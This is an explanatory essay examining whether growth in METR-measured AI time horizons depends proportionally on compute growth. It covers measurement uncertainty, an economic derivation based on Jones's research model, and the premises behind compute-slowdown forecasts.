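# Does growth in AI time horizons depend proportionally on growth in compute?

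## Time horizons, compute and the claim that links them

The time horizon (Y) of an AI system is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizons of the best systems had grown exponentially since 2019. Over the same period, AI developers exponentially increased the computation, or "compute", they used to build such systems. Compute requires money, chips and electricity, and it is unclear whether developers can keep increasing it at that pace until 2030. If growth in time horizons depends proportionally on growth in compute, slower compute growth would slow time horizon growth by a predictable amount.

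### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks while being timed, and used the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of each task. For 21 tasks it had no usable human time, so a researcher estimated the length.

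An AI agent, meaning a language model plus the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, then attempts every task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/Y)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals Y, the chance is one half, so Y is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon lies where the same curve crosses 0.8, at Y × (1/4)^(1/k). For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a k of 0.86 has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one. This fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, although the two doubled at almost the same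 pace, every 204 and 207 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent with that horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of people new to the work, who can be much slower than people familiar with it. When METR compared groups of people on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

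### Growth rates and the trend

Exponential trends are easiest to compare in logarithms. The growth rate g of a quantity is the change in its natural logarithm per year. If a time horizon triples from 60 to 180 minutes in a year, g is ln 180 − ln 60, or about 1.10 log points a year. When g is constant, the quantity follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart and doubles every 0.693/g years, which is about seven and a half months in this example.

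In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a second version of its measurements, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares its doubling times for the 50% horizon with the original doubling time. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from the doubling times.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | g (log points a year) |
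|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (about 7 months) | 1.2 |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 1.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 2.9 |

The three January periods overlap, so the long-run figure already includes the fast recent years. Growth since 2024 has run at more than twice the long-run rate, and the explanation for the speed-up depends a good deal on which kind of compute one counts. But some of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, METR's doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

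### How firm the measurements are

Two months after that release, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves had inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and removing it cut recent values by up to 20%. The January figures predate the correction. The effect on the trend is small because a 20% cut is 0.22 log points, or about four weeks of growth at the rate since 2024.

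The scarcity of long tasks is a more serious problem. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's note also describes an experiment that changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this was a strict improvement on its real performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

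The task lengths are also uncertain. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and by the note's reckoning, 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. This leaves a lot of room for error among the long tasks, where the newest models' time horizons fall.

By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of its tasks. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This lower bound is of little use for dating a change in the trend, because it is compatible with growth after February that continued at the same rate, sped up, or slowed somewhat.

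METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. That would be a g of 2.3, between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. These figures are second- or third-hand and deserve less weight than the January table, but they show no sign of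 a slowdown. AI systems did less well on work that calls for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the systems designed for them useful. Earlier that month METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI speeds up research at one developer rather than time horizons.

It is unclear how far horizons on METR's tasks carry over to other work. In a METR note of January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve fitted to each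 month's figures, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, crosses 50% at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The fit is crude because it uses only two points per month, and OpenAI's figures are estimates. Still, the October horizon is far short of a working week, while the implied doubling time of about five months is not very different from METR's.

Reanalyses of METR's own data also find an uncertain level and a steadier slope. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Horizons have also grown so much, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to many hours now, that a factor of two hardly matters over the whole period. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) took account of failed human attempts and of tasks that few people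 or nobody had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

This is partly reassuring for an argument about growth rates, but an error that grows with task length does change the slope of the trend line. For instance, if METR put its strongest people on its hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. In his note, Kwa reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that consistently misjudging the long tasks, most of which no human has been timed on, could distort the acceleration of 2025. I therefore don't treat the rows of the table as equally reliable.

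 The long-run slope is the firmest of them, and the slope since 2024 is the one most exposed to errors in long tasks.

METR's curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible rising curve to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their fit, difficulty rises steadily over most of the range of task lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold step. Their curve predicts results on held-out tasks better than a straight line does, mainly for GPT-4-era models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

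They also estimated each system's underlying ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore track a general ability at software tasks more closely than it tracks human minutes. This matters little for claims about how ability responds to compute within the range of the data, but it matters more for forecasts, because the tasks in this dataset stop at about 30 hours and a month-long task may not lie on the same line.

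### Kinds of compute, and elasticity

Training compute (C) is the compute a developer uses for the final training run of a released model. Experimental compute (E) goes into trial runs and research that do not directly produce a released model. R&D compute is the sum of the two, and excludes inference compute, which runs models after training. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the factor by which better methods multiply the value of each unit of training compute. Effective compute is the product A × C, so if C triples and A doubles, effective compute rises sixfold.

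The horizon elasticity (γ) is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute, with other inputs held fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates it at about 0.45, based on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. At that value, ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.45), provided the elasticity stays constant over that range.

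### The claim

In November 2025, Parker Whitfill of MIT, the independent researcher Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of METR claimed that the growth rate of time horizon is causally proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. They derive this from an economic model in which larger training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms both require compute, and from the observation that horizons and compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. They then apply it to OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, under which growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, which they call "primarily illustrative", AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The result holds only if AI systems do not start to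 speed up their own development without needing more compute.

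## What "causally proportional" claims beyond two matching trends

"Causally proportional" is a claim about what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a chip shortage multiplied the growth rate of R&D compute by some factor k and left everything else that feeds AI progress alone. On this claim, the growth rate of time horizon would change by the same factor once AI development had adjusted. In symbols, with c a constant:

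g_Y = c × g_C

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, so g_C can stand for the growth of both.

An intervention on compute growth also changes algorithmic progress, because more compute allows more experiments, which would produce better methods. c includes this effect, while the horizon elasticity γ leaves it out. The paper's figures give a c of about 0.88, nearly twice the γ of 0.454. The result also depends on what changes compute growth. A collapse in investor confidence would slow hiring as well as chip purchases, and both would contribute to the slowdown in horizon growth that followed.

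The claim is that growth in compute causes growth in time horizon, with a fixed ratio, c, between their growth rates. Matching trends alone can't establish this, since two quantities can rise together for years without either affecting the other. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, but the theory works with any fixed ratio. If c is 0.88, ten times the R&D compute eventually makes the horizon about 7.6 times as long, whereas it would be ten times as long if the horizon were proportional to the amount of compute.

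Causal proportionality is also a much stronger claim than that compute contributes to AI progress. If compute were one contributor among several, horizon growth would equal some multiple of compute growth plus a constant b for everything else. Proportionality requires b to be zero. If b were large, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by much less than half.

### Why the historical trends fit many explanations

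Other inputs grew alongside compute while time horizons rose. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Developers also spent heavily on training data, and the stock of published research kept growing. Any of these could have caused part of the rise in time horizons.

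The trouble is easy to see in numbers. A seven-month doubling time is a g_Y of 1.19 log points a year, and compute grew by about 1.35. Let each log point of compute add a to the logarithm of the horizon, and let each passing year add b regardless of compute. The historical trends then require only that

1.35a + b = 1.19

The equation holds with a = 0.88 and b = 0, which is proportionality. It also holds with a = 0.454 and b = 0.57, and with a = 0 and b = 1.19, in which case compute has no effect. More years of the same steady growth would not show which pair is correct, because all three would still fit.

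Forecasters often extend the horizon trend by date alone, which leaves open whether horizon growth depends on compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) by the end of 2029 if horizons double every seven months, or by the end of 2027 if they double every four. The post adds that compute growth might slow around 2030, but a trend fitted only to dates can't be used to estimate how much that would affect horizons.

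Estimates of the returns to research have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They take efficiency and inputs to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1. This calculation is right if research inputs drove the improvement. If algorithms would have improved at that pace anyway, the ratio would still be about 1, even though the true return to extra research would be zero.

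Comparing individual models instead of trends raises another problem, because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, which assumes algorithmic quality depends only on the date. But a developer with good algorithms might train on more data because it is well run, or on less because it is already ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, algorithms improve by 45% a year, but the estimate is 16.5% when the correlation between hidden algorithmic quality and dataset size is 0.5, and 93% when it is −0.5.

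The bias may be large. The exponent linking dataset size to a model's error is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' historical data. If selection explained the whole gap, their method would overstate algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, still treats the objection as potentially devastating.

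The proportionality argument is less exposed to this bias in one respect, because its γ comes from comparing models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families, where the algorithms barely differ. But this comparison only shows the effect of more training compute with given methods, not why the methods improved.

### Progress bought with compute and progress on its own clock

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.265 log points a year, or about 3.5-fold. The compute growth of 1.35 follows from their formula. Dividing a g_Y of 1.19 by a γ of 0.454 gives growth in effective compute of about 2.62, and subtracting 1.265 leaves 1.35, so training compute nearly quadrupled each year. Put back together, the figures reproduce the historical trend:

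g_Y = 0.454 × (1.35 + 1.265) = 1.19

Suppose that compute growth halves to 0.675 log points, so that compute roughly doubles each year. If all algorithmic progress comes from compute, g_A also halves, to about 0.63. But if algorithmic progress comes from accumulated know-how, outside research or anything else that does not respond to compute, g_A stays at 1.265.

| Case | g_C | g_A | g_Y | Doubling time | Fall in horizon growth |
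|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, either explanation | 1.35 | 1.265 | 1.19 | 7 months | |
| Compute growth halved, progress bought | 0.675 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 14 months | 50% |
| Compute growth halved, progress on its own clock | 0.675 | 1.265 | 0.88 | 9.4 months | 26% |

Compute growth accounted for 1.35 of the 2.615 log points by which effective compute grew each year, or about 52%. Halving compute growth therefore cuts effective compute growth by about 26%. Horizon growth falls by the same percentage whatever the value of γ, because γ multiplies horizon growth equally before and after the change.

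Both explanations fit 2019–2025 equally well because the first row of the table is the same for both. Whitfill and colleagues calculate the 1.265 as the growth in effective compute that training compute does not account for, and this remainder is the same size whatever produced it. Their test on Llama and Qwen does not distinguish between the explanations either, because it concerns only γ, which is the same in both. They acknowledge in a footnote that the test cannot single out their model.

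The 26% is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for algorithmic growth runs from 0.667 to 3.614 log points a year. With compute growth held at 1.35, the clock explanation gives a 33% fall in horizon growth at the low end and a 14% fall at the high end. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data multiply efficiency about tenfold a year (80% interval 2 to 50), which would give an 18% fall. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The bought explanation gives a 50% fall in every case, so the faster algorithms have been improving, the more it matters whether compute produced the algorithmic improvement.

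The true figure may well lie between the two. If half of algorithmic growth responded in proportion to compute and the other half did not respond, the fall would be 38%.

More compute might also increase algorithmic gains without any new experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so switching to the Transformer saved proportionally more compute at larger scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms, to two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.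 A developer could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress as it enlarged its training runs, even if it discovered little.

This would support a close link to compute, but the 88% does not carry over to time horizons. METR's series begins with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and the switch to Transformers alone makes up 72% of the reconstructed gains. The γ measured on Llama and Qwen already reflects how well Transformers respond to compute, so that advantage cannot also account for the 1.265. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters, using a series of ever larger Transformers with one further improvement. The series' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. Newer methods such as reinforcement learning may also bring larger gains at scale, but the study covers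 innovations only up to 2023, and its experiments are tiny compared with the training runs it extrapolates to.

### Evidence that could separate the two

If growth in experimental compute causes algorithmic progress, developers whose experimental compute grew faster should have improved their algorithms faster. Developers clearly differ in how good their methods are. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14% to 18% of performance differences between models to the company that built them, and finds that among smaller models some developers are up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. These differences rule out the possibility that algorithmic efficiency depends only on the date. They would be evidence that compute causes progress only if the efficient developers were also the ones whose experimental compute had grown fastest.

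Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest checking whether progress comes mostly from large developers with a lot of compute. They also explain that the answer could mislead because ideas spread. For example, language models use techniques first developed for computer vision. A developer with little compute can copy what one with more compute found, so differences between developers would understate the effect of compute even if compute had made every discovery possible.

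Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, come close to a comparison of this kind. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for research compute, based on changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. If substitution is easy, a developer short of compute could keep improving its algorithms by hiring, and the effect of a compute slowdown would move towards the clock figure. Whitfill and Wu tried two specifications, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

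Progress among models trained with similar amounts of compute does not show whether capability growth depends on compute growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the capabilities of such models have risen over time, although the estimates vary widely. But developers may have used more compute each year on experiments to find the methods that made those models better, so the improvement could still depend on growth in compute.

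A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers, and Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of research labour as well. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses would be weak evidence, but they would at least be about changing compute while staff stays fixed, which never happens in the historical trends.

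Even a good trial would not establish proportionality. It would measure how much more a team finds over some months with a larger compute budget, while the proportionality claim concerns growth over years, which also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A positive result would also not show that compute is the only input whose growth sustains research. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, asks whether the most important advances need a lot of compute to demonstrate. If they do, a trial with small budgets would miss them and make compute look less important than it is.

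A natural experiment could test the causal claim at full scale. Whitfill suggests looking for an event that changes compute allocations without changing the quality of algorithms. A late delivery of chips to one developer might qualify. Export controls are a less clean case because they could push a developer to work harder on efficiency, which would change its algorithms directly.

An industry-wide slowdown in compute growth would test the claim most directly, but the result would take time to become clear. On the figures in the table, horizons would grow by 0.59 log points a year if progress depends on compute and by 0.88 under the clock explanation. Horizons under the clock explanation would be only about a third longer after one year and about 2.4 times as long after three. The gap would open more slowly at first, since algorithmic progress would take some months to respond to the fall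 in compute growth. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, so a year or two of results would probably not distinguish the two explanations unless measurements improved.

Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year before its post without much growth in training compute. This may be partial evidence that progress does not depend on compute, but training compute covers only the final runs of released models. The improvement could have come from compute that developers used for experiments.

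## The economic derivation, step by step

Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better algorithms by using compute for experiments. They use two equations to derive a fixed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth from this assumption. The first relates time horizon to training compute and algorithms. The second relates algorithmic progress to experimental compute, and comes from a model economists use to explain long-run growth in living standards.

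### Jones's model of research

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built the model to fix a fault in earlier theories of growth. In those theories, productivity grows at a rate proportional to the amount of research (Jones 1998, *Growth*). Doubling the number of researchers would double productivity growth, so growth would keep accelerating as the population rose. Growth in twentieth-century economies did not accelerate this way. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) changed the theory so that long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, because a growing population supplies a growing number of researchers.

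In AI, algorithmic efficiency takes the place of productivity and experimental compute takes the place of researchers:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with λ and β both above zero

The left side is the improvement in algorithmic efficiency per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, with θ as a constant for how productive research is in general:

g_A = θ × E^λ / A^β

λ describes what happens when a developer does more research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the experimental compute makes algorithms improve twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller, for example because some experiments duplicate others. β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same amount of experimental compute produces half the percentage improvement it did before. A β of zero would bring back the earlier theories, in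 which a constant research effort produces constant growth.

As a simple example, suppose λ and β are both 1, with units chosen so that each unit of experimental compute adds 1 to A. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1, and the developer uses 1 unit of experimental compute in the first year.

| Experimental compute | A after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | Gain in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
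| Stays the same | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.2× |
| Doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2× |
| Quadruples every year | 2 | 6 | 22 | 86 | 342 | 4.0× |

With constant compute, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If compute doubles or quadruples every year, algorithms eventually improve by the same factor each year. If the developer in the last row switches from quadrupling its compute to doubling it after year 5, its algorithms improve by 2.5×, 2.2× and 2.1× in the next three years. The switch halves the growth rate of compute in log points, and after a short adjustment, algorithmic progress also slows by half.

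Chips are a real example of ideas getting harder to find. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. If β had been zero, growth would have sped up 18-fold too. He estimates that β is about 0.2 for chips, and about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1.

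In the long run, only the ratio λ/β, the return to research, matters. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) solves Jones's equation exactly. In the solution, A^β increases over any period by an amount proportional to the sum of E^λ over that period. When experimental compute grows exponentially, recent years dominate the sum. At 1.35 log points a year and a λ of 1, the latest year alone makes up about three quarters of it. The developer's starting efficiency therefore soon has little effect, and A becomes proportional to E^(λ/β).

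Suppose λ/β is 0.95, the estimate Whitfill and colleagues use. A one-off doubling of experimental compute, on top of its usual growth, would eventually make algorithms about 1.9 times as efficient as they would otherwise be. Algorithmic progress would speed up for a while and then return to its earlier rate. Only faster growth in experimental compute would speed it up permanently.

Erdil and colleagues consider Jones's equation appropriate when exponential growth in inputs should eventually lead to exponential growth in efficiency. Past AI progress fits that description at least roughly, because experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have both multiplied every year.

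### From two equations to one ratio

The other equation relates time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function, so the horizon may rise quickly or slowly with effective compute, and the rate of increase may change. But the equation assumes that algorithms affect the horizon only by multiplying training compute, so doubling A has the same effect on the horizon as doubling C.

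The derivation starts by taking logarithms of this equation and differentiating with respect to time:

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying it by the horizon elasticity γ gives the growth rate of the time horizon. At this stage, γ can vary with the level of effective compute. This result follows from calculus alone and holds whether or not compute produces algorithmic progress.

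Compute enters as a cause of algorithmic progress in the next step. Taking the logarithm of Jones's equation for g_A and differentiating gives the speed at which algorithmic progress itself accelerates or slows:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ × g_E − β × g_A

If algorithms are improving too fast for the growth in experimental compute to sustain, the right side is negative and progress slows. If they are improving more slowly than that, progress speeds up. With g_E constant, algorithmic progress settles at the rate where the two terms cancel, which is the steady state:

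g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Algorithmic efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Neither the amount of compute nor θ appears in this line, so neither affects the long-run growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the gap between g_A and its steady-state value halves within months when compute grows as fast as it has, so they treat the steady state as if it always held.

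Putting this into the equation for g_Y gives:

g_Y = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

More training compute now raises the horizon directly, and more experimental compute raises it by improving algorithms. To get a single measure of compute, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute. C, E and their sum then all grow at the same rate:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_(E+C)

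The 1 in the brackets stands for larger training runs, and λ/β for the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If λ/β is 0.95, larger training runs contribute 51% of horizon growth and better algorithms contribute 49%. If the shares of compute change, the equation gains a correction term proportional to the difference between g_C and g_E, which Whitfill and colleagues expect to be small.

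The factor γ × (1 + λ/β) is the ratio c between horizon growth and compute growth.

### Why the elasticity has to be constant

The last equation doesn't yet make horizon growth proportional to compute growth, because γ could change as effective compute increases. If γ fell by half while compute growth also halved, horizon growth would fall by three quarters. Whitfill and colleagues use the historical trends to rule this out. Their lemma comes from rearranging the equation:

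γ = g_Y / [(1 + λ/β) × g_(E+C)]

From 2019 to 2025, time horizon and R&D compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, and λ and β are constants in the model. Everything on the right side was therefore constant, so γ must have been too.

A constant γ determines the shape of F. It means that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, with α as the line's starting level:

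ln Y = α + γ × ln(A × C)

This is a power law, Y ∝ (A × C)^γ, so every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, however long the horizon already is.

With γ constant, the proportionality claim follows:

g_Y = c × g_(E+C), where c = γ × (1 + λ/β)

Any two constant growth rates have a constant ratio, so this proposition adds very little as algebra. It matters because of the parameters that make up c. γ describes how AI systems respond to effective compute, while λ and β describe how research works. If none of these depends on how fast compute is growing, c stays the same when compute growth changes, and the equation can predict the effect of a slowdown.

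The lemma also requires algorithmic progress to be steady, not just growth in horizon and training compute. Suppose algorithmic progress had not reached its steady state by 2019 and sped up from 1.0 to 1.6 log points a year by 2025, while training compute grew at a steady 1.35. Horizon growth could then have stayed at 1.19 only if γ had fallen from 0.51 to 0.40. The charts of horizon and compute would look exactly the same as under a constant γ, but the horizon would be getting less responsive to effective compute, and a forecast based on a constant γ would be too optimistic.

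Changing shares could also hide a change in γ. If experiments already took most of the compute and developers shifted even more away from training runs, total R&D compute could stay on its straight line while effective compute grew more slowly. Steady horizon growth would then mean that γ had risen.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the lemma covers only the levels of effective compute that developers reached in those years. That range is wide, since training compute growing by 1.35 log points a year and algorithmic efficiency by 1.265 multiply effective compute by about 6.5 million in six years. But the forecasts go well beyond it, and the derivation gives no reason why γ should stay at 0.454 there. If γ does stay at 0.454, going from GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours to a month of work (167 hours), a 74-fold increase, takes about 13,000 times as much effective compute.

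Whitfill and colleagues extend the power law because it has held approximately over many orders of magnitude, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee it will hold after 2025. Newer models have since reached time horizons part of the way to a month. Cunningham and colleagues point out that there is little data on training compute after 2024, so these models are of limited help in checking γ.

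### The seven premises

The argument, including its use for forecasting, rests on these premises:

1. Constant growth of both series. Time horizon and R&D compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025.
2. Effective compute as a product. Algorithms and training compute affect the time horizon only through A × C.
3. A power law. Time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, including at levels that no developer has reached yet.
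4. Experimental compute as the only research input. Growth in staff, data or outside research does not improve algorithms independently of compute.
5. Constant shares. Training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total.
6. Fast convergence. When compute growth changes, algorithmic progress reaches its new steady rate within months, and the improvements soon appear in released models.
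7. No self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems do not speed up their own development without growth in compute or human labour.

Premise 3, the power law, is partly a conclusion. The lemma derives the power law for 2019 to 2025 from premises 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, so only extending it to higher levels of effective compute requires a separate assumption. A direct test of the power law over those years is still useful because it does not depend on the other premises.

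Premise 2 requires that an algorithmic improvement save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If some improvements save proportionally more in large runs, as the experiments on Transformers and LSTMs suggest, no single value of A applies at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the horizon could then respond differently to better algorithms than to more training compute. A γ measured by varying training compute would describe only the response to training compute.

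The causal claim depends most on premise 4, since algorithmic progress that comes from staff or outside ideas could continue through a compute slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues justify the premise by suggesting that compute is the main bottleneck in AI research, and they say they chose it partly because it simplifies the equations. A weaker condition would be enough for some slowdowns. If a shortage of investment slowed hiring and chip purchases by the same proportion, the two inputs would still act like a single input, and proportionality would hold.

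Jones's equation builds in premise 7 in two ways. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency as one where the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, while outside inputs such as staff and compute stay fixed. In Jones's equation, this would require a β below zero, so that each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find, but the model sets β above zero. The model also has no term for research done by AI systems, so a longer time horizon can't lead to better algorithms.

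### Do the numbers fit together?

The equation for c allows a check on the estimates. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at 0.454, and with a λ/β of 0.95 the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth should be:

c = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89

In OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, the two trend lines have nearly the same slope, so the observed ratio is close to 1. If compute grows by 1.35 log points a year, horizons double every seven months at a ratio of 0.89 and every 6.2 months at a ratio of 1. The difference is well within the uncertainty. Whitfill and colleagues built the compute series from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, then converted dollars into computation by guessing which chips the company used, what they cost and how much of their capacity was in use.

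The check could have failed with other estimates of λ/β. Jones's estimate for the US economy implies a value of about 0.33, which would predict a ratio of 0.61, and the value of about 5 for chips would predict 2.7. But the close agreement depends partly on the choice of estimates.

The 0.95 comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The paper divides the growth of algorithmic efficiency, 1.1 log points a year, by the growth of research inputs at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew by 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of 0.67, based on a guess that it made up 59% to 75% of research spending. The weighted average of the two growth rates is 1.15, and 1.1 divided by 1.15 is about 0.95.

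This is the return to a mix of compute and staff, whereas premise 4 allows only compute. Dividing 1.1 by 1.3 instead gives a λ/β of 0.85 and a ratio of 0.84, still fairly close to the observed slopes.

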